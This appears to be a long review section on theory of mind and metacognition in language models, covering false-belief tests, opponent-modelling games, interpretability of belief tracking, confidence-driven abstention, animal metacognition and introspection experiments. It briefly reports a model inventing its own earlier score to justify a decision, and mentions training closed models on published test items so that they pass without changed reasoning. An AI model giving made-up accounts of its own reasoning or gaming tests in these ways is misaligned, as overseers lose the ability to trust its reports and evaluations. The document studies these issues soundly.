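Most positive results show only that a model's answers match people's, while altered stories are usually meant to test how the model computes them. This explains how Kosinski and Ullman could both have been right about the same model. It also means that failures on altered stories can show that a model differs from people only if people pass the same stories, as Strachan and colleagues show. Companies can also train closed models on published alterations, so that a later version passes those items without computing the answers any differently. Hu and colleagues call this "training away".

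Researchers have tried to keep tests difficult for models by generating stories automatically. Sahin and colleagues describe ExploreToM, a program by Sclar and colleagues that varies who enters, leaves, moves objects and passes on information. On stories selected for difficulty, GPT-4o answered correctly 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never did. These scores don't estimate how often the models would fail on typical stories. Both models date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores don't show the limits of current models.

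Other results depend on the task. Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched adults on nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks that Bob believes about Carla, and did better than them at six levels of nesting. In 2026, Lupu and colleagues presented Decrypto, a communication game in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. The language models they tested played worse than people, and worse than simple programs that compare word meanings. A model can apparently answer questions about beliefs very well and still play badly when its own success depends on what others believe.

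### Games against an opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this use of theory of mind with two games. They compared 251 people, 67 in one game and 184 in the other, with four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 2,099 runs from the models, but these are repeated plays by the same four models, so the sample of models is smaller than the number of runs suggests.

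In the inspection game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. At the same time, an employer decided whether to inspect. The employee did best by working when the employer inspected and shirking when it didn't. The employer was a program, based on earlier human play, that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for what its own choices would lead the employee to expect.

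The researchers compared three accounts of how players learned. In reinforcement learning, the player repeats whatever has paid off and doesn't represent the opponent at all. In "fictitious play", the player estimates how likely the employer is to inspect and updates the estimate after every round:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (what the employer did − old estimate)

An inspection counts as 1 and no inspection as 0, and η is the learning rate. If the employee's estimate is 0.50 and η is 0.3, an inspection raises the estimate to 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.65. In "influence play", the employee also considers how the employer will react to the employee's last move. If the employee has just worked, the employer may expect more work and inspect less, so the employee lowers the estimate, say from 0.65 to 0.60. This is second-order reasoning because it concerns what the opponent believes about the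 player. In a fourth account, players chose at random in fixed proportions and did not learn.

Some models played twice, once normally and once with an instruction to predict the employer's move first. GPT-5 didn't need this instruction because it already reasons before it answers.

| Player | Rounds worked | Rounds switched | Payoff (0 to 1) | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.545 | influence play |
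| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.533 | influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.371 | reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.556 | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.359 | reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.502 | fictitious play |
| Gemini, predicting first | 23% | 22% | 0.448 | influence play |

GPT-5's payoff did not differ significantly from people's, and neither did GPT-4.1's when it predicted first. These results don't rule out a difference. The data are compatible with GPT-5 being anywhere from about half a standard deviation worse than people to very slightly better. All the other models did clearly worse than people.

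Predicting first helped every model that tried it, even when its predictions were poor. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance and DeepSeek did no better than chance. Gemini did worse than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round. Before being told to predict, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time, which an employer that learns can easily exploit. Across all the groups, including people, those that switched more often also earned more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from playing less predictably rather than from understanding the opponent.

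The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played in blocks of 40 rounds against programs of different sophistication. A level-0 program doesn't consider how its opponent reasons. A level-1 program assumes it faces a level-0 player and tries to beat that player, while a level-2 program assumes it faces a level-1 player. The best reply is always to reason one level higher than the program. For the language models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because these models tend to favour particular words.

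GPT-5 outperformed people at every level, by about 1.6 standard deviations overall. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse and GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above its opponent in all three cases, whereas people clearly did so only against level 0.

The comparison wasn't quite even. Every prompt listed the results of the last ten rounds and GPT-5 had no time limit, while people had to remember the results and choose within three seconds. People also played all three programs in turn, whereas each run of a model faced only one, and the researchers combined the runs into sets of three afterwards. GPT-5 therefore never had to adjust to a new opponent after getting used to another. Its results show it can play well against opponents of different levels, which is impressive, but they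 are weaker evidence of whether it can change its approach during a session.

### What a best-fitting model shows

Influence play fitted GPT-5's choices best among the accounts that the researchers compared, but one of those accounts would have come first even if all of them were wrong. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 reasoned about its opponent's beliefs.

This happened with DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning best explained its normal play in the inspection game, but a player simulated with the fitted values worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1%. For GPT-5, simulated influence play reproduced the payoff and the share of rounds worked, but switched moves in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. So influence play captures much of what GPT-5 did but misses something about when it switched. For people, the simulation roughly matched all three measures.

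When Gemini predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own, influence play best explained its choices, even though its stated predictions were mostly wrong. A player's choices can therefore resemble second-order reasoning even when it is bad at predicting what its opponent will do.

Which model best explains a player's choices can also depend on how researchers penalise complexity. In rock-paper-scissors, a model called ToMk ranked first for GPT-5. A rival called CHASE, which estimates after every round how sophisticated the opponent seems, fitted GPT-5's choices equally well but ranked lower because it is more complex. The claim that GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning comes from CHASE. The researchers used CHASE because it gives round-by-round estimates, which is reasonable for describing play but doesn't show that GPT-5 makes those estimates itself. Players whom CHASE classed as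 adapting more often also didn't score significantly higher, though runs of the same language model may be too alike for such a relationship to show.

A behavioural rule could explain these results too. A player who spots a pattern in the last ten rounds, such as the program's tendency to play whatever would have beaten the player's favourite move, can exploit it without representing what the program expects. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that fitting choices doesn't reveal the mechanism, which they couldn't examine because the models were closed. The fits do show that GPT-5 wasn't playing at random or just repeating moves that had worked.

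### How language models keep track of beliefs

Open models allow more direct tests. Prakash and colleagues followed belief questions through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found a procedure that they call a lookback, because the network stores a label in two places and later uses one copy to find the other:

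1. As the model reads, it labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label for the first drink.
3. When the question asks what Bob believes is in the bottle, the final position collects the labels for Bob and the bottle. Attention matches these with the copies at "beer" and brings back the label for the first drink.
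4. About twenty layers later, attention uses that label to find the word itself, and the model answers "beer".

The labels explain how a patch could make the model answer "beer" when its answers in the two original runs were "coffee" and "tea". The patch carried over the label "first drink", and the first drink in the new story was beer.

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model uses another lookback. It forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later positions use that label to retrieve information about Bob's actions. Patching that sentence alone changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question alone changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required patching both. This would be expected if the two places held matching copies of a label, since changing only one would break the match.

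These results show that the model doesn't answer such questions by recalling a story or loosely associating Bob with beer. They provide less evidence about false beliefs, because each character fills a different container. Carla may not know what is in the bottle, but she can't be mistaken about it. The text also states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer this from a closed door or a trip to school.

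Sahin and colleagues studied beliefs that really were outdated, and later connected their results with the lookback. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads that signal an outdated belief come before the heads that fetch the answer. In false-belief stories, these later heads normally attend to the old location. When the researchers removed the signal, the later heads attended more to the current location, and adding the signal to true-belief stories had the opposite effect. The signal seems to determine whether the model looks up the old value or the current one, and a lookback may then find the right word.

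The same signal responds to outdated photographs and to copied lists in Python programs, as earlier sections described. A vector made from the programs moved the model's answers about beliefs by 15.6 logits, about three-quarters as much as one made from belief stories. The belief vector transferred less well to the programs, where it had only 36% of the code vector's effect. The tasks therefore share part of a mechanism but probably not all of it.

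Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar in three small models. They used texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Other texts gave the second colour as a belief, a dream, a memory or a possibility. Directions they trained to control one type of context also controlled the others, and belief was no exception. The belief texts state explicitly what somebody believes, so they test whether a model can keep a belief separate from the facts, but not whether it can infer one.

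The mechanistic work makes memorised stories an unlikely explanation, since machinery specific to the plots of false-belief tests shouldn't turn up in Python. It doesn't exclude a general rule, such as giving the old value if the change came after the character last looked, and the current value otherwise. Sahin and colleagues concede that an abstract template like this could fit their results. They also describe a kind of story they have not yet tested, in which a character watches an object move and is later told, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. If she believes this, she should look in the old place, but the rule would give the new one.

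## Metacognition: acting on one's own uncertainty

A model may answer questions about what other people know and still be bad at judging what it knows itself. Metacognition has two parts, monitoring one's own cognitive states and controlling what one does about them, and either can occur without the other. A student who suspects that an answer is wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control, while crossing out every answer, good or bad, would be control without monitoring.

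### Accuracy, calibration and sensitivity

A system is accurate if it gets many answers right. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It is sensitive if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A system that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. A system that reports 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is perfectly sensitive, but it is badly calibrated unless it is almost never wrong.

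Here are five invented answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

Accuracy is 60% and average confidence is 72%, so the system is overconfident by 12 points. Researchers measure its sensitivity with the area under the type-2 ROC curve. A type-2 judgement is about one's own answer, whereas a type-1 judgement is about the world. The area is calculated like an ordinary ROC area, with right answers as the targets, so it gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table has six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer 1 has higher confidence than both wrong answers, 3 and 5. Answer 2 ties with answer 3 and is higher than answer 5, while answer 4 is lower than answer 3 and higher than answer 5. With the tie counted as half, the total is 4.5 out of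 6, or 0.75. Subtracting 12 points from every rating would remove the average overconfidence but leave the area at 0.75, because the order of the ratings would stay the same.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions and had modest sensitivity, with an area under the curve of 0.778.

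The area also depends on how good the subject is at the task, which makes it hard to compare a strong model with a weak one. Psychologists therefore calculate meta-d', the d' on the task at which an ideal observer's confidence ratings would be as sensitive as the subject's. Dividing it by the subject's actual d' gives the M-ratio. A subject with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so its confidence reflects only some of the information behind its answers. A ratio above 1 means that its confidence reflects additional information. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models' sensitivity and M-ratios as generally weak to moderate.

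### Animals that decline a test

Monkeys can't report their confidence as a percentage, so psychologists let them decline to answer. *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2003) reviews such experiments with people, monkeys and a dolphin. In a typical one, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a right answer and a delay for a wrong one, or it can choose a third symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the lines get closer in length, much as people do.

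*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton in which macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out from others after a delay. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. They declined more often after long delays, when their memory was worse. A macaque could learn to skip trials whenever two lines look similar without monitoring its own uncertainty, but that kind of explanation is harder to sustain for Hampton's result.

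The monkeys might have been responding to the delay itself, but Hampton also compared their accuracy on tests they chose with their accuracy on tests they had to take. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four. It will be right on 70% of forced tests. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on nearly all the tests it chooses. A monkey that responded only to the delay would do equally well on chosen and forced tests after the same delay. Crystal (2019) calls the advantage on chosen tests "accuracy divergence". Hampton's monkeys showed it, and *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports it in monkeys that had to remember the order of pictures.

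In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, rhesus monkeys answered a memory question and then bet on their answer by touching one of two symbols. One symbol gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues looked for a confidence signal in the brains of rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right to indicate which was stronger. The researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while the rats waited to learn whether they would get a reward. Even for the same mixture, many of these neurons fired differently depending on whether the rat had chosen correctly. When rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, they did so more often after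 choices that were more likely to be wrong.

A simple mechanism can explain this. The rat's sense of smell is imprecise, so a mixture that is 60% odour A may seem like 70% on one trial and 49% on another. On the second trial the rat chooses wrongly, and its reading is close to the 50% boundary. The distance from the boundary therefore helps predict whether the choice was right, even when the mixture is the same.

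### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that these animals make flexible decisions but denies that the decisions are metacognitive. The key distinction in *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) is between a process that is "above" another and one that is "about" it. Attention controls perception, but nobody counts it as metacognition, because it doesn't represent perception. A macaque facing two similar lines can foresee that either choice will probably lead to a dull wait, and so prefer to skip. It is estimating a risk in the world, which it can do without thinking about its own mind.

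Carruthers's *Two Concepts of Metacognition* gives a similar account of the memory tests. A monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever it remembers seeing. If it has forgotten the picture, it has nothing to put in place of X, so it declines the test. People who take such tests say they opted out because they felt unsure, but they may be interpreting their behaviour after the fact.

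Experiments with capuchin monkeys provide some support for distinguishing the ability to detect uncertainty from the willingness to act on it. Capuchins hardly used the opt-out in early experiments, and researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that the capuchins didn't mind the risk, since guessing between two options succeeds half the time. When experimenters offered six options, so that guessing succeeded less than a fifth of the time, capuchins began to opt out sensibly. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, had already complained that animal research didn't separate monitoring from control. An animal that never opts out may be unable to detect its uncertainty, or it may detect it and guess anyway.

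Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues with autistic and non-autistic adults. Autistic adults did as well as non-autistic adults on an opt-out task modelled on the animal tasks, but worse when they had to rate their confidence. In both groups, scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated. If both tasks drew on the same self-knowledge, the scores should have been related. The result fits Carruthers's view, but two separate kinds of metacognition would also explain it, and short tests can produce low correlations because they measure individuals unreliably.

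### The Delegate Game

Opt-out tests are useful for monkeys, which can't describe their uncertainty, and also for language models, which describe theirs fluently but may be imitating the many human descriptions in their training data. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented its own earlier score when explaining why it had passed a question to a teammate. In one explanation, it gave its score on the practice questions as 22% and concluded that it should defer, while in another it gave 64% and concluded that it should answer.

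Ackerman's Delegate Game does not use such explanations. A model first takes a baseline test. Later it sees the results of a practice round with a teammate. Then, for each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If it can use information about its own confidence, it should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

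A model could also do well by recognising questions that look hard for anybody. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, its length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, where available, experts' ratings of its difficulty. Some models also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer, and Ackerman controlled for that too. The result is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things go together once the influence of others has been removed. With a single control it is

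partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃·r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Suppose that whether the model got a question right at baseline has a correlation of 0.40 with whether it chose to answer that question in the game, and that each has a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for this apparent ease reduces the first correlation to (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, so half of the apparent self-knowledge came from how easy the question looked.

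Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Newer models tended to do better, but few showed the effect on all four sets. Correctness is a harsh standard, though, because a model may use its confidence well and still fail if that confidence is a poor guide to the truth. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which measures how widely its probabilities are spread:

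entropy = −[p(A)·ln p(A) + p(B)·ln p(B) + p(C)·ln p(C) + p(D)·ln p(D)]

Entropy is 1.39 if each of the four options has a probability of 0.25, and about 0.17 if one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. Entropy's partial correlation with the decision to answer or delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

That figure has a possible mechanical explanation. In the multiple-choice game, the model picks the most probable of five tokens, four for the answers and one for delegating. Suppose it always gives delegating a probability of 0.30. When it is sure, one answer might get 0.61, and the model picks it. When it is unsure, the four answers might get 0.175 each, so it delegates, although nothing has assessed its confidence. To check for this, Ackerman had several models first state only whether they would answer, then showed them the question again. They generally still delegated more on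 questions where their baseline entropy had been high, but the effect was smaller.

Models also made poor use of the information they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others followed misleading cues. Several delegated questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Asking models how confident they were worked even worse. In most cases, their ratings depended more on the surface features of the question, and less on their entropy, than their decisions in the game did.

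### The Second Chance Game

Confidence in an answer is different from knowing what the answer will be, since a person can feel that she knows a name without being able to produce it. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what its answer will be. The prompt repeats a question from the baseline test and states that the model's earlier answer was wrong, even if it was right. The model must give a different answer without being shown the earlier one, so it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid it.

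Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 40% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version, it scores 0.25. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. The best models made only about half of the change they should have.

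A raised score could have other causes, and Ackerman tested three of them. A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, but all the models with raised scores did better. A model that picked implausible options would not favor its second choice from the baseline test, and Ackerman could not rule this out for several models. A model could also make its answers noisier, which would raise their entropy, and some models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, did show higher entropy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions, which suggests that their post-training matters.

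These checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. When told that its answer was wrong, a network could lower the score of whichever option currently scores highest, without representing that option as its earlier answer. This would still use the model's own preferences, which no outside cue supplies, but it would be too little to count as predicting its own behaviour. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. This is odd, because a model that could clearly predict its own answer should be at least as good at avoiding the answers it was sure of.

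### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the areas, each answer came with two further choices. The model had to keep or withdraw its answer, and to bet or decline to bet that it was right. The main measure is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

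Like d', delta compares a hit rate with a false-alarm rate, so a model that withdraws everything or nothing scores zero. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept almost every answer. DeepSeek R1 answered every question in four of the areas correctly and then withdrew more than 90% of its answers. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, with an average delta of at least 15 points.

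The most accurate models weren't the most discriminating. Leaving R1 aside, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for its delta, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked ninth for accuracy and first for its delta, with an average of 39.4 points. But accurate models make few errors from which to calculate a delta. Sonnet's highest delta, 93.0 points, came from an area with 88 questions, where it answered 97.7% correctly and made only two errors. Withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones would give exactly that delta. Its average over the other four areas is about 26 points, so its first place is much less secure than its overall average suggests.

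When a model keeps every answer, Cacioli takes this as a sign of monitoring without control. But the behaviour alone doesn't show that the model is monitoring, because a model with no information about its errors would also keep every answer. This is the same objection that Goldsmith and Koriat raised.

The sixth area tested choices that models made before answering. They could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half, or decline and get a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli takes this to show that the model monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its behaviour. But a hint can't earn more on average than a direct answer unless the model's chance of being right without one is below 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the right choice.

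### From confidence to abstention

The studies so far show that models' choices correlate with their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to show that confidence causes the choices. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain, and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

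GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. At a confidence of 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain. However, confidence was a strong predictor only compared with difficulty, and GPT-4o used little of the information in its confidence when deciding whether to answer. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had a type-2 area of 0.90. If the usual bell-curve assumption is roughly right, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have raised accuracy above 90%.

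For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%, and steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the best answer.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers made the steering vector by contrasting questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. Such a vector may represent a readiness to answer, so adding it could reduce abstention even if it had nothing to do with confidence. The 67% is also unsurprising. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer, which means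 the supposed cause was nearly the same as the effect.

Another experiment told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the confidence recorded earlier affected what they did. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. But its decisions depended on both the instruction and something specific to each question.

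In a separate prompt, the models saw their own answers and rated how likely each was to be right, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure still helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for the other. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered could partly predict both measures. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the competition between the answer options.

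### Comparison with people

Steyvers and Peters find several similarities between people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, and in one comparison on the same tasks, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Both can improve with training. The way confidence is judged may also be similar. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how often its answers agree, and according to one theory, people base their confidence on how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

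Models and people differ mostly in how they use the uncertainty signal. A model's token probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence it states in words. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training on people's preferences helps make models less likely to express doubt, since people prefer confident answers. Liu and colleagues describe work by Cash and colleagues in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. Models also confuse their own beliefs with the speaker's when they interpret an uncertain statement.

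### Is acting on a confidence signal metacognition?

The suspicion that a model's choices "only depend on difficulty" could mean that the model responds to features that make a question hard for anyone, as a monkey might respond to a long delay. The controls in Ackerman's and Kumaran's experiments are evidence against this as a full explanation, though surface features influenced many of the models Ackerman tested as strongly as the models' own uncertainty did.

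Carruthers's objection still applies after those controls. He accepts that the subject acts on its own uncertainty but denies that the uncertainty is itself a thought about being uncertain. A model whose probabilities are spread over four names is uncertain about who won a prize. It can abstain because of this without representing that it is uncertain, just as Kepecs's rats could give up waiting because the odour had seemed close to the boundary.

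Those who call such behaviour metacognition use a broader definition, which requires only monitoring and control. Smith and colleagues credit animals with a high-level decision process because the animals set a criterion for when to answer and adjust it. By the broader definition, the better models have some metacognition, though it is unreliable and they often fail to use it. This definition is also the one that matters to somebody who wants a model to flag its own likely mistakes. Meeting it gives little support to claims of self-awareness, which require the model to represent its own states, the second-order condition that Carruthers sets.

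The ratings in Kumaran's study come closest to meeting that condition, because the model has to evaluate its own answer. But it reads that answer in the prompt, and could assess it as it would anyone else's. If another model that read the same answers could predict the first model's abstentions as well as these ratings do, the ratings would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

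## Metacognition: detecting and reporting internal states

Someone who finds an old shopping list in her coat pocket that includes flour and yeast may infer that she had been planning to bake. She has learned something about herself, but not by introspection, because anyone else who found the list could have made the same inference.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, turn this idea into a testable requirement. By their definition, a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. They had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens. A model might infer that its temperature is high from the oddness of its own text, but any other reader might do the same. The models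 could appear to introspect under a more lenient definition, but they did not meet this one.

"Introspection" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a system introspects if it accurately reports one of its states, the state causes the report, and nobody without special access could have known about the state. In the strong sense, the system must also represent the state as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, illustrates the difference. If experimenters stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and end with "love" because that word is now the most probable. The report is true, and the stimulation caused it, but the model may not have registered anything about its own state before it wrote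 the word.

Researchers disagree about whether people introspect in the strong sense. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists link introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an illusion. Carruthers, who doubted that animals' opt-out choices were metacognitive, thinks people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

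### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. One is privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations, with content such as "my answer was a guess".

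A model can meet the condition of privileged access without meeting the other. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a list of activations exceeds a threshold. The size is

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

Activations of 3 and 4 form a vector of length 5. If an experimenter adds a vector that doubles them both, the length becomes 10, and a rule that prints a fixed sentence whenever the length exceeds 7 will print it. This rule could detect every alteration, and someone who saw only the prompt could not match its accuracy. But the rule responds only to the length, so it would print the same sentence if an unusual prompt had made the length exceed 7.

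A language model uses its activations for everything it does, so using them is not enough to count as introspection. For example, a model uses its internal representation of a film review's sentiment to classify the review as favourable. Singh and colleagues compare what introspection also requires to reflection in programming. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

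Accuracy alone therefore can't establish introspection in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would help. First, if a feature represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Third, researchers should be able to separate what the feature represents from the cue that activates it, for example by testing large activations that nobody altered and alterations that don't change an activation's size. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

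Success at predicting one's own behaviour has the same limitation. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and a model predicted these better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But the first model could have silently worked out its answer and then identified the property from that answer. This would require access that the second model lacks, but the first model would not need to represent the process that produces the answer.

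Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) also object in *Me, Myself, and π* that many evaluations fail to separate metacognition from general knowledge or from a model simulating itself in text. For their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, they define introspection as hidden computation over a model's parameters and its policy (how it assigns probabilities to outputs). This definition excludes a model that writes out its answer and then describes it, but it seems to include one that does the same thing without writing the answer out. It is therefore closer to the weak sense than to the strong one.

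### Labels made from a model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues tested introspection by asking models to predict labels that came from their own activations. They used short sentences about behaviour, such as one in which a speaker tells her crying baby that she loves her. For each sentence, they measured how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction and converted the result into one of two labels. The direction came either from a probe trained to detect ethical violations or from a principal component, along which activations vary a great deal. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label new ones. The models did well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor their activations.

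But a model could learn from the examples that the label marks unkind behaviour, without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always giving the more common label.

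For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the task doesn't require access to later activations.

The classifier result is the more convincing of the two. A shuffled direction is arbitrary, and a system might have good access to some of its states without being able to report an arbitrary mixture of them. People can say that they are angry, for example, but we wouldn't expect them to report a random combination of their neurons' firing rates.

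Singh and colleagues raised a similar objection to an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The labels sorted the statements into three bands by how strongly the true or the false answer showed up in the model's activations. Llama-3-70B correctly predicted its own labels 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from 450 sentences, while the model had 30. But its scores show that much of the information needed to predict the labels is in the names themselves, perhaps because the labels partly reflect how common each name is.

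### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

Lindsey's method avoids this problem, because the state that the model has to report isn't in the text. He first used it in 2025 on several versions of Claude:

1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average for other words gave a vector for the concept.
2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
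3. On some trials he added the vector to the activations in one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Another language model judged the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept and could then notice the odd word in its own text. Claude did this in one trial. It denied detecting anything, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

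Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Models that had been through only the first stage of training had success rates no higher than their false-alarm rates, so later training seems to matter.

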